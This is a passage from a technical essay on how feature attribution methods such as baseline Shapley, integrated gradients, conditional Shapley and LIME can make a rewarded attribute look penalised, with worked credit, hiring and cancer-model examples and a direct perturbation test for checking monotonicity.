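| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

When experience rises from 1 to 3 units, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the credit that integrated gradients assigns to experience falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. At 9 units, the credit is only 0.09. A candidate who saw these explanations in successive years could well conclude that the employer had begun to penalize experience.

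This happens because integrated gradients changes its whole path when one feature changes. The slope for experience is (*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂))², which is constant along any straight line from zero. It is 1/4 on the line to (1, 1) but 1/16 on the line to (3, 1), where experience is three times training at every point. Tripling experience therefore lowers its attribution from 0.25 to 3 × 1/16 = 0.1875. Baseline Shapley doesn't have this problem because raising experience only extends the comparisons it already makes. In this example, experience adds nothing when it comes before training and the whole score when it comes after, so it always gets half the score.

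Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, so when a monotone model scores a person, raising one feature's value never lowers the credit that feature gets, provided the other values stay the same. If two people differ in more than one feature, the person with the higher value of a feature can still get less credit for it. For example, a candidate with 1 unit of experience and 4 of training scores 0.80, with 0.40 credited to experience. A second candidate with 2 units of experience and 0.5 of training scores 0.40, with 0.20 credited to experience. The second candidate has twice as much experience but gets half as much credit for it.

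### Short delays that look worse than long ones

Baseline Shapley has trouble when comparing features. Chen uses the risk score

$$f = \log(1 + 10\,x_{\text{long}} + 9\,x_{\text{short}}),$$

with natural logarithms. A long delay always counts for slightly more than a short one, and each further delay adds less than the one before. Take a borrower with four long delays and one short one, and compare them with a borrower who has none. The risk score rises from 0 to 3.91:

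| Order of switching on | Four long delays add | One short delay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Long, then short | 3.71 | 0.20 |
| Short, then long | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Average (baseline Shapley) | 2.66 | 1.25 |
| Per payment | 0.67 | 1.25 |

The explanation assigns almost twice as much risk to the short delay as to each long one, so the borrower might decide that letting a payment become seriously late is better. The model provides no such incentive. The explanation suggests one because the curve is steepest at the start. When the short delay is added first, it is assigned the whole increase from the steep part. The four long delays are always added together, so even when they come first, their average includes the flatter part that follows. Integrated gradients adds long and short delays at the same time, in proportion, and assigns 0.80 to each long delay and 0.72 to the short one.

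Chen found the same problem in a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, with constraints that ranked late payments by length. For a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one payment 60 to 89 days late, baseline Shapley assigned more risk per payment to the shorter delay, but integrated gradients did not. Lenders who use boosted trees can't switch to integrated gradients, though. Even for a neural network, the method relies on the model's output at inputs such as two and a half late payments, which never occur in the training data.

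The total attributions look more reasonable, since the long delays get 2.66 together and the short one 1.25. With two features, the gap between their baseline Shapley values is always

$$A_{\text{long}} - A_{\text{short}} = f(x_{\text{long}},\, x'_{\text{short}}) - f(x'_{\text{long}},\, x_{\text{short}}),$$

which here is 3.71 − 2.30 = 1.41. Baseline Shapley therefore correctly ranks what the long delays would do alone against what the short delay would do alone. It is only the division by the number of payments that goes wrong. A lender who uses baseline Shapley could show totals and avoid any statement about the effect of one payment.

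### Why no method satisfies everything

Chen concludes that neither method meets all the monotonicity requirements and calls for modified or new methods. The older work on sharing bills implies that any method that meets them all must give up some other property.

Suppose the risk depends only on the total number of late payments, so long and short delays count equally. Average strong pairwise monotonicity then applies in both directions and requires the same attribution per late payment for each feature, which makes each feature's share proportional to its count. Economists call this average cost pricing. Friedman and Moulin prove that no linear method that gives zero to features with no effect can satisfy both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity. Since average strong pairwise monotonicity implies average cost pricing, no such method can combine it with demand monotonicity either.

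Few developers would want a method that attributes the output to features the model ignores. Linearity may be easier to give up, but it lets a program explain a sum of several hundred trees by explaining each tree separately. A developer could also restrict the model, since the proof covers methods that must work for all cost functions. The conflict disappears for additive models.

### Is demand monotonicity the right demand?

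Chen argues that an explanation doesn't always need demand monotonicity. An attribution compares a person with the baseline, while "one more late payment" compares the person with their own earlier record, and the two comparisons need not change in the same direction. To explain a change over time, Chen suggests using the earlier record as the baseline. For the candidate whose experience rose from 1 to 3, the baseline would be (1, 1), and both methods would attribute the whole increase of 0.25 to experience, since nothing else changed.

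Chen's numerical example is less convincing. It caps the risk:

$$f = \min(0.2\,x_{\text{long}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{short}},\; 0.3).$$

A borrower with one delay of each kind gets 0.2 for the long delay and 0.1 for the short one. A borrower with four short delays has already reached the cap, so a long delay would add nothing. Chen infers that long and short delays should count equally once the cap applies, so a borrower with two of each would get 0.15 for the long delays and 0.15 for the short ones. The share of long delays would then fall from 0.2 to 0.15 as their number rises, which Chen takes to violate demand monotonicity. But the number of short delays rises too, and demand monotonicity applies only when a single feature changes. It forbids the share of long delays from falling when a second long delay is added, but allows it to fall when a second short delay is added. Baseline Shapley and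 integrated gradients both give the borrower with two of each 0.2 for long delays and 0.1 for short ones.

The general argument is still sound. When integrated gradients gives a candidate's experience less credit as that experience grows, a sensible interpretation is that training has become the bottleneck and therefore gets credit for most of the score. It is a mistake to read the shrinking share as a penalty. An employer who explains one decision to one candidate may not need demand monotonicity.

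It matters when people compare explanations. A borrower who receives one every year, always against the same baseline, will notice if late payments appear to count for less after another late payment. Using last year's record as the baseline fixes this, but it changes the question from "why is my risk high?" to "why did my risk change?" A borrower who has just been refused probably wants the answer to the first question, and a first-time applicant has no earlier record to use. If a lender wants a fixed baseline and expects borrowers to compare explanations, it should prefer baseline Shapley, despite the trouble with short and long delays.

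### Several features, one kind of behaviour

Credit data usually spread late payments over several features, and a lender may want to report one total for all of them. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, show that adding up the separate attributions can fail even when each one behaves well. Their example is

$$f = \sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3),$$

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The features *x*₁ and *x*₂ describe late payments, and *x*₃ can stand for something that lowers the risk, such as a good credit score from another agency. The baseline is zero. When *x*₁ rises from 2 to 4, the borrower's record gets worse:

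| Attribution | Borrower (2, 2, 2) | Borrower (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁, baseline Shapley | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| *x*₂, baseline Shapley | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Late payments in total, baseline Shapley | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Late payments in total, integrated gradients | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Late payments as one feature, group Shapley | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attribution to *x*₁ rises, as demand monotonicity requires. But *x*₁ is now high enough to outweigh the good credit score on its own, so the attribution to *x*₂ falls by more than the attribution to *x*₁ rises, and their total falls. The actual risk is close to 1 for both borrowers.

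Chen and colleagues recommend group Shapley, which switches all the late-payment features on or off together, as one feature. The earlier proof of demand monotonicity then applies to the whole group. If the lender also wants a figure for each feature, the Owen value divides the group's share among its members by a similar averaging. The same approach handles a payment that moves from one count to another as it becomes more overdue. In a model of the Give Me Some Credit data, moving one payment from the 30-to-59-day count to the 60-to-89-day count lowered the total attribution of late payments under baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, but not under the Owen value.

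Grouping also protects against arbitrary choices in how a lender keeps its records. One lender might count delays under three months and delays over three months, while another counts all delays and delays over three months. Both sets of counts contain the same information, and the model can give every borrower the same score with either. But in an example from Chen and colleagues, the late-payment total under baseline Shapley is about one half with one set and two thirds with the other. Group Shapley gives the same total for both. Integrated gradients does too in this example, although its totals can change if the lender replaces an amount with a ratio.

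However, grouping doesn't solve the problem of long and short delays. In the logarithmic example, long and short delays are the only two features and belong to the same group, so the Owen value equals baseline Shapley and again gives 0.67 per long delay and 1.25 for the short one. Someone also has to decide which features belong together. Late payments clearly do, but it is less obvious whether income belongs with debt.

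### Risk and language

*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) extends these requirements to attributions of an outcome's risk, such as the variance of a portfolio's return, rather than the outcome itself. Whether the model is monotone in a feature then doesn't determine the sign of that feature's attribution. If *X* follows a normal distribution centred on zero, *X* and −*X* have the same variance, although one rises with *X* and the other falls. Suppose a portfolio is the sum of two assets with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of −0.5. The return rises with each asset, but Chen's formula for variance gives the less volatile asset an attribution of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The negative sign is correct, because adding this asset offsets some of the other's swings and cuts the variance from 9 to 7. Chen therefore states the requirements in terms of the risk itself. If including a feature never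 lowers the risk, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be negative, and the Shapley value satisfies this requirement.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies baseline Shapley to FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. Words have no numerical scale, but some can be ordered, since "strong" is more positive than "stable". The paper compares a sentence about a company's earnings with a neutral baseline sentence. With "strong earnings", the tone was 0.94, and baseline Shapley attributed 0.95 to "strong" and 0.05 to "earnings". With "stable earnings", the tone was 0.87, and the attributions were 0.57 to "stable" and 0.34 to "earnings". The more positive word got the larger attribution, as demand monotonicity requires. But the tone fell by only 0.07 while the word's attribution fell by 0.38, so the difference between two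 attributions is a poor measure of how changing a word affects the tone.

Baseline Shapley satisfies nearly all of Chen and Guo's requirements, including one for comparing models. Under this requirement, a feature that raises one model's output at least as much as another's in every context must get at least as large an attribution in the first model. Attributions could therefore be used to compare how heavily two lenders' models count late payments. Chen and Guo show that no such guarantee exists for different features in different models, such as late payments at one lender and income at another.

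Chen and Guo also applied Chen's earlier suggestion about baselines. They had a GPT model rate the risks that the shoe company Crocs disclosed in its annual report for 2021, with the 2020 report as the baseline. The rated change in risk was 5.33 on a scale up to 10. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80, which they trace to debt from an acquisition, while economic risks contributed −0.70 as the pandemic eased.

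All these guarantees depend on how the model behaves, but Chen and Guo take the order of the words from ordinary usage. "Strong" is better than "stable" before "earnings" but worse before "competition", so an accurate model will not rank the two words the same way in every sentence. Chen and Guo also sometimes apply their pairwise requirement backwards. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" got an attribution of 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and they cite the requirement to conclude that gross margin matters more for Tesla. The requirement specifies what the attributions must be if the model consistently ranks one phrase above the other. A larger attribution shows only that the phrase had more effect on average across the sentences that baseline Shapley constructed, and the model could still rank the two phrases the other way in some of them.

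## Correlated features: how a rewarded attribute can appear penalised

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients can guarantee certain signs because they use only the model and a fixed baseline. Conditional Shapley also uses data about other people, since it averages the model's scores over everyone who shares the person's known values:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Each newly revealed feature narrows this group, which changes the likely values of the features still hidden. This can give savings a negative attribution even when the model rewards them.

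### Income and savings

A lender's model gives each applicant a score of 0.9 × income + 0.1 × savings. Income is 1 for people with a regular income and 0 for others, and savings work the same way. Most of the lender's customers have one or the other, since many are young employees or retired people living off their savings:

| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| No income | 10% | 40% |
| Income | 40% | 10% |

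The average score is 0.50. An applicant with both an income and savings scores 1, so there is 0.50 to divide between the two attributes. Only one in five people with an income has savings, so this group averages 0.92. Only one in five people with savings has an income, so that group averages 0.28.

| Order of revealing | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42 | 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 |
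| Savings, then income | 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 | 0.28 − 0.50 = −0.22 |
| Average (conditional Shapley) | 0.57 | −0.07 |

The attribution for savings is −0.07 because of the −0.22 in the second row. In these data, someone with savings probably has no income, and income counts nine times as much towards the score. An applicant with an income but no savings scores 0.9, and conditional Shapley assigns +0.10 to their lack of savings. Anyone who compared the two explanations would conclude that savings lower an applicant's score by 0.17, when they raise it by 0.10.

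The common version of SHAP uses independent averaging, which fills in absent features from the whole population. Half the population has an income and half has savings, so the model's average output is 0.95 when only income is fixed as present and 0.55 when only savings are. The applicant with both gets +0.45 for income and +0.05 for savings. The applicant without savings gets −0.05 for savings, and the difference of 0.10 equals the effect of savings in the model.

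Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear models with two features. Each feature is first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so here "yes" becomes +1, "no" becomes −1, and the weights become 0.45 and 0.05. With *z* for the rescaled values, β for the weights and ρ for the correlation,

$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \beta_{\text{savings}} z_{\text{savings}} + \frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_{\text{income}} z_{\text{savings}} - \beta_{\text{savings}} z_{\text{income}}\bigr).$$

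The first term comes from independent averaging and the rest from the correlation. In the example, ρ is −0.6, which gives 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.40 = −0.07. With these weights, any correlation below −0.25 makes savings look harmful for the applicant with both. A positive correlation has the same effect if the other feature counts against people. If a model slightly rewards experience but heavily penalises age, conditional Shapley can give an experienced candidate a negative attribution for experience.

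Sundararajan and Najmi's earlier false alarm, with the score 100*x* + *y*, is even more lopsided. Their data contain equal proportions of people with both features, only *x*, and only *y*. Among people who have *x*, conditional Shapley attributes +16.08 to *y* for those who lack *y* and −7.92 for those who have it, even though having *y* raises the score. The method therefore fails demand monotonicity.

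### Features that the model never uses

In another of their examples, the score is *y*² and the model ignores *x*. Almost everyone has an *x* of 1 and a *y* of 1 or 2. One person has 5 for both and scores 25, which is 22.5 above average. Conditional Shapley gives 11.25 to each feature, because nobody else has an *x* of 5 and so knowing *x* is enough to identify this person and predict the score.

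The same thing happens whenever each of a person's values is unique in the data. Whichever feature comes first identifies the person and gets the whole gap, so all features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Exact incomes and account balances are often unique. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Averaging over people with similar rather than identical values reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

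Conditional Shapley values also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths within five years from data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, conditional Shapley gave it some of the credit and gave the other features less, while independent averaging gave it none.

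Independent averaging always gives zero to a feature that the model uses for nobody, but if the model uses the feature for some people, the others can get a nonzero value for it too. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) analyses models that switch between two formulas. Suppose a lender's model does not use the savings of existing customers but gives new customers four points for every $1,000 saved. Half the customers are new, and savings are unrelated to whether a customer is new. An existing customer whose savings are $10,000 below average then gets −10 for savings, although saving more would not change this customer's score. This happens because half the orderings reveal savings before customer status, when the new customers' formula still counts.

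### When a lender says it did not use ethnicity

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyses a model that uses only one of two correlated yes-or-no features. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants in the north of a city 1 and those in the south 0. The city has two ethnic groups of equal size. Nine in ten members of group A live in the north, and nine in ten members of group B live in the south. For a member of A in the north, conditional Shapley attributes +0.3 to the district and +0.2 to ethnicity. Independent averaging attributes +0.5 to the district and nothing to ethnicity.

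A non-zero conditional attribution for ethnicity therefore doesn't disprove the lender's claim that its model never received ethnicity as an input. Sundararajan and Najmi warn against drawing that conclusion in fairness checks. A conditional attribution of zero doesn't prove the claim either. If the correlation between income and savings had been −0.25, savings would have got zero for the applicant with both, although the model uses savings.

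But the lender's claim may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Members of A score 0.9 on average and members of B score 0.1, because the district acts as a stand-in for ethnicity. Independent averaging doesn't reveal this, whereas the conditional attribution at least hints at it. Chen and colleagues see this as a use for conditional Shapley, though they concede that simpler tools, such as checking correlations, can also find stand-ins. However, the conditional attribution doesn't show whether the model uses ethnicity or the district. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a sensitive feature perfectly correlated with a harmless one. If every member of A lived in the north and every member of B in the south, conditional Shapley would give each feature +0.25, whichever one the model used.

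The model's input list is better evidence of whether it received ethnicity, and comparing the two groups' scores is better evidence of whether the groups fare differently.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Independent averaging has its own problem, because it includes the model's scores for people who couldn't exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. The training data contain no such people, so these scores are unreliable, but they still affect the explanations given to real people.

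For example, suppose half the people in the data are children without a licence, who score 40, a quarter are adults without a licence, who score 60, and a quarter are adults with one, who score 70. A licence adds ten points for everyone who could have one. If the model scores a licensed child at 50, independent averaging attributes +7.5 to a licensed adult's licence. If the model scores a licensed child at 0, the attribution is −5, so a rewarded attribute again appears penalised. Conditional Shapley gives +11.25 in both cases because it doesn't use the model's scores for licensed children. A monotonicity constraint would also prevent the negative attribution, since a licensed child could then not score below 40.

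Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional averaging agree in general only when features are independent, so with most real data someone has to choose between them. Rozenfeld, who works at the American bank Capital One, argues for independent averaging on causal grounds. Changing one of a model's inputs does not change the others, and only independent averaging is consistent with this. In the income and savings table, the first row would be right if income affected savings, and the second if savings affected income. Conditional Shapley averages the two rows, although both can't be true and neither describes how the model works. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed, whereas the impossible people created by independent averaging are a practical problem that developers can partly fix.

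That goes too far, because the figure of 0.28 is a correct forecast of the score of someone about whom we know only that they have savings, and it requires no assumption about causes. The mistake is to read the attribution as the effect of having savings. Chen and colleagues take a middle position, in which independent averaging is "true to the model", conditional averaging is "true to the data", and the right choice depends on the purpose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise recommends both, because independent averaging describes the model's formula and conditional averaging can reveal hidden dependencies.

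Chen and colleagues tested their position on two tasks. For the first, they trained a linear model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an American lending site. They then ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to the average, from the highest down. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent averaging. This is weak evidence, because in a linear model the attribution from independent averaging is exactly the change that such a reset produces, so this method was almost certain to do better.

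The other task was to find which genes affect the response to a cancer drug. The researchers used real gene measurements but simulated the response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. Conditional Shapley found more of the 40 because it spread the credit across each group of correlated genes, whereas the model had picked single genes from those groups, sometimes the wrong ones. This would help a biologist looking for candidates for further tests.

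Independent averaging is better for checking a monotonicity norm. The norm concerns what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and conditional averaging lets the others change too. However, readers can't tell from the label "SHAP" which method a developer used. Chen and colleagues point out that the original SHAP paper defines its values by conditional averaging but approximates them by independent averaging.

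When two features are nearly interchangeable, retraining a model can reverse their ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that switching to conditional Shapley values does not remove this instability if the two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

### How LIME gets a sign wrong

LIME avoids Shapley averaging, but it also has to make up people, and its coefficients can have the wrong sign for two reasons.

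One is how LIME handles numerical features. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure. LIME splits each feature into four bins with roughly equal numbers of people. It then creates 5,000 artificial people by drawing a bin at random for each feature, independently of the others. It records which of their features fall in the same bin as the candidate's, and fits a linear model to their scores, giving more weight to artificial people who match on more features. The coefficient for experience therefore compares the candidate's own bin with the other three.

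This comparison may not show whether the model's score rises or falls with experience. If the average scores in the four bins are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the score rises with experience. But for a candidate in the second bin, the other three bins average 26.7, so the coefficient is 20 − 26.7 = −6.7. Developers can turn off the binning, in which case the coefficient estimates a slope.

The slope can still have the wrong sign if the neighbourhood is too wide. Take the earlier score of 40 + 3 × years + 50 × licence − 4 × years × licence, in which a year of experience is worth +3 points without a licence and −1 with one. Suppose LIME explains a licensed candidate's score without bins, and half the artificial candidates have no licence. If each unlicensed candidate counts *w* times as much as a licensed one with the same experience, the fitted slope for years is

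$$\frac{-1 + 3w}{1 + w}.$$

The slope is positive whenever *w* is above one third. With two features, LIME's default width makes *w* more than a half, so experience appears to help this candidate and the violation goes unnoticed. A narrower neighbourhood would give the right sign. But Garreau and von Luxburg show that narrow neighbourhoods need far more artificial people for a stable answer and, when features are binned, shrink the coefficients towards zero. They recommend wide neighbourhoods, which make the explanation more stable but less local, and consider the default satisfactory.

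Garreau and von Luxburg find that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives coefficients of zero to features the model never uses. They also find that for linear models its coefficients are proportional to the model's weights, although with bins the constant of proportionality is negative for someone in a low bin. But when they explained a nonlinear model of wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied the width. Amoukou and Brunel found the same problem in lending when they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 80 per cent of a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and ran LIME on the rest. When they halved the width, 20 per cent of the coefficients changed sign. For each of those coefficients, at most one of the two widths gave the right sign, and the test doesn't show which, if either.

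Unrealistic artificial people may also affect the results. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people in American census data. A separate program flagged 35.9 per cent of LIME's artificial people as unusual, compared with 10.1 per cent of real people it had not seen before. Burger also ran LIME on complete records sampled from similar real people. The most important feature differed between the two versions in 90 per cent of cases, whereas drawing a new sample of real records changed it in 8 per cent. The average error at the person's own values was 0.089 with LIME's own sampling and 0.043 with real records. The two versions differ in more than how realistic their samples are, so Burger doesn't attribute the gap to any single cause. The experiment also didn't check signs.

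Burger also shows that a linear explanation can fit well on average but poorly near the point being explained. In a test on artificial data with a similar kind of local model, only 4.3 per cent of the sampled points were close to that point. The average squared error among those close points was 0.109, about twice the 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood. A good overall fit therefore does not guarantee that the coefficients are right near the applicant.

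### The Bank of England staff simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino measured how much correlation between features affects four common explanation methods. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. They consider this typical of credit and economic data.

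They fitted four models to each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a model as a whole. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled. They repeated everything 500 times and compared the rankings with the true weights on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

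Agreement was close to 1 for all four methods when features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true weight took its place.

The simulation measures how well each method ranks features by importance. It doesn't measure whether the signs are right, so the results don't show how often a rewarded attribute would appear penalised. Negative agreement means that a method ranked important features below unimportant ones, and a method could rank every feature wrongly and still get every sign right.

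Cickovic and Serafino judged each explanation against the weights that generated the outcome, which may differ from what the model learned. If a random forest relies on a feature that merely correlates with an important one, a faithful explanation will rank that feature highly and be scored as wrong. Part of the drop may therefore come from the models rather than the explanations.

Cickovic and Serafino don't think conditional Shapley is a practical remedy, because it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. An exact calculation would need a separate distribution for every possible set of known features, and a model with 50 features has more than a thousand trillion such sets. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting attributions for groups of related features, and changing a model's inputs directly to see how its output responds.

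## Detecting violations by testing the model

The Bank of England staff suggest changing a model's inputs and watching the score, which is the most direct way to check a monotonicity norm. Anyone who can run the model can score a person, change one feature and score them again, without choosing a baseline or assuming anything about how features vary together.

### The direct test

1. List the features that a norm covers, and write down which way each may move the score.
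2. Take a person from the data and move one listed feature by one step, for example to the next value that occurs in the data. Leave everything else unchanged.
3. Score the original and the copy, and subtract.
4. Repeat this for every person and every listed feature.
5. For each feature, record how often the score moved the wrong way and by how much at most.

If the score must not fall as feature *k* rises, let *x*ᵢ be person *i* and let *x*ᵢ⁺ᵏ be the copy with feature *k* one step higher. The test computes

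$$\Delta_{ik} = f(x_i^{+k}) - f(x_i),$$

and any negative result is a violation. Someone already at the top of the scale has no higher step, so the developer moves the feature down instead and checks that the score does not rise.

Under the earlier score, 40 + 3 × years + 50 × licence − 4 × years × licence, a licensed candidate with five years of experience scores 85, and the copy with six years scores 84. One extra query reveals the penalty for more experience, although baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both gave this candidate +5 for experience. Testing 10,000 applicants on five listed features requires 60,000 scores, which takes little computation for a typical credit model.

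Finding no violations does not prove that the model is monotone, because the test covers only the people in the data and the steps taken. The curved résumé score, 40 + 4 × years − 0.1 × years², peaks at 20 years, so one-year steps reveal the decline only if the data include someone with at least 20 years. Large steps can also miss it, since candidates with 15 and 25 years both score 77.5.

Keeping "everything else unchanged" also needs care when one feature is calculated from another. The Give Me Some Credit data that Chen uses include both monthly income and the ratio of monthly outgoings (debt payments and living costs) to income. Suppose a borrower earns $4,000 and has outgoings of $1,000, a ratio of 25 per cent. If the test raises income to $5,000 and keeps the ratio fixed, it also raises outgoings to $1,250. That is a valid check of the formal rule, but most people who think higher income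 should not count against a borrower have in mind someone with the same outgoings. To test that norm, the developer has to lower the ratio to 20 per cent.

Applicants usually cannot run the test themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let people query the model with a limited set of alternative inputs. They intend it mainly for showing that a mistake in someone's data changed the decision, but an applicant could also use it to check whether a higher income would have lowered their score.

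### Individual curves and averages

A developer can also move a feature through its whole range for one person and plot the score. The result is an individual conditional expectation curve, which Freiesleben and colleagues mention as a more direct way than LIME to find conflicts with monotonicity. If the score should never fall as the feature rises, any falling stretch is a violation for that person or for an otherwise identical person with a different value of the feature.

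With thousands of people, the plot becomes a tangle of lines, and developers often show only the average, as a partial dependence plot, and this can hide violations. In the licence example, the individual curves rise by three points a year for unlicensed candidates and fall by one point a year for licensed ones. If one candidate in five has a licence, the average curve rises by

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2

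points a year. It would fall only if more than three quarters of the candidates had a licence. A falling average does prove a violation, because an average of curves that never fall cannot fall. A rising average proves nothing about any individual, and a norm against penalising good attributes protects individuals.

Researchers also use such averages to check language models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of racial bias in a language model's mortgage decisions, plots average approval rates by credit score to check that they rise with the score. This is a sensible way to test whether the model can read a credit score, which is the plot's purpose in the study. But a model could pass this test and still penalise some applicants for having a higher credit score.

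### A cancer model that failed the test

The bladder cancer study by Abbas and colleagues is the most thorough use of the direct test so far. Their data come from a trial that enrolled 472 patients at 51 British sites between 2007 and 2012. They excluded patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the 435 patients who remained, 153 had a recurrence.

They trained boosted trees on 18 features to predict recurrence. For seven of these, published clinical risk systems established which values were worse, and a worse value must not lower the predicted risk. They divided the patients into five parts, then trained a model on each set of four parts and measured its accuracy on the fifth. Doing this for ten different divisions gave 50 models, or "folds". In each, they moved every training patient's value for each of the seven features to the next-worse value in the data.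 They then trained the same models with monotonicity constraints.

The table shows averages over the 50 folds. The correlations are between a feature's value and its SHAP attribution across patients.

| Feature | Tests in which risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) | Correlation, unconstrained | "SHAP violations", unconstrained | Correlation, constrained | "SHAP violations", constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
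| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 | −0.66 | 99.7% | +0.67 | 0.0% |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 | −0.85 | 94.7% | +0.88 | 2.1% |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 | −0.78 | 91.3% | +0.91 | 0.4% |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 | +0.34 | 38.9% | +0.91 | 10.8% |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 | +0.87 | 10.8% | +0.92 | 5.5% |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 | +0.84 | 8.4% | +0.87 | 4.5% |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 | +0.78 | 1.6% | +0.79 | 0.6% |

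Carcinoma in situ is a flat, aggressive form of the disease. Adding it to a patient's record lowered the predicted risk in nine tests out of ten, by up to 20 percentage points.

The model had learned this pattern from the patient data. The cancer returned in 45.1 per cent of patients at the lowest stage, 28.4 per cent at the next and 18.8 per cent at the third. Abbas and colleagues suspect that doctors treated the more advanced cases more aggressively, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, but the trial has no measure of treatment intensity independent enough of severity to test this. Logistic regression learned the same pattern, with a negative weight for carcinoma in situ in all 50 folds and for stage in 41.

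Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, yet the boosted trees lowered the predicted risk in 19.7 per cent of tests that raised the number of tumours. Abbas and colleagues call this the decisive result because it can't be explained as the model reproducing a pattern in the data. That is slightly too strong, since a pattern that holds across all patients can reverse within a subgroup, but overfitting is the more likely explanation. A standard formula they cite gives a minimum of 1,454 patients for a model with 18 features, more than three times as many as they had. A larger trial might remove the violations for the number of tumours, but probably not those for stage.

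None of the usual checks revealed the inversion. The average AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference well within chance variation. An accurate model of these patients would reproduce the inversion, so measuring accuracy could hardly reveal it. Calibration, which compares predicted risks with the actual frequency of recurrence, showed only that the model predicted somewhat too many recurrences. Correcting this left the inversion in place, because the correction passes every prediction through the same rising curve and so keeps the predictions in the same order.

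One weakness of the test is that some of its copies may be medically impossible. The third stage in these data, "Tis", means carcinoma in situ, which is also recorded as a separate feature. Moving a patient to Tis while the other feature still records no carcinoma in situ creates a contradictory record. This may affect some of the tests on stage, but it can't explain the falls for carcinoma in situ or for grade.

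A model can pass the test and still hardly respond to severe disease. The constraints removed the false reassurance that severe disease had given, but in the constrained models stage, grade and carcinoma in situ dropped to 17th, 15th and 18th of 18 in importance.

### Was SHAP blind?

Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that SHAP, accuracy and calibration all failed to reveal the inversion. The SHAP importance chart did miss it, since neither stage nor carcinoma in situ made the top ten, but the signed SHAP values showed it. For stage, grade and carcinoma in situ, the correlation between feature value and attribution was strongly negative, and more than 90 per cent of the SHAP checks failed. Elsewhere in the paper they claim, more narrowly and accurately, that SHAP *magnitude* failed to reveal the inversion. A SHAP chart of all 18 features, with each patient's dot coloured by feature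 value, would probably have been enough to expose the problem.

Even a single patient's explanation contained a hint of the violation. For a 76-year-old with the highest tumour grade and the lowest stage, grade lowered the predicted risk by 0.6 percentage points and stage raised it by 0.5, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. But a doctor would probably have overlooked such small contributions to a predicted risk of 27 per cent.

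The signed values are less reliable when a model goes wrong for only some patients. For the number of tumours, the correlation was +0.84, which looks acceptable, although one test in five failed. A correlation across patients describes the general trend, so, like an averaged curve, it can hide violations that affect only a minority of them.

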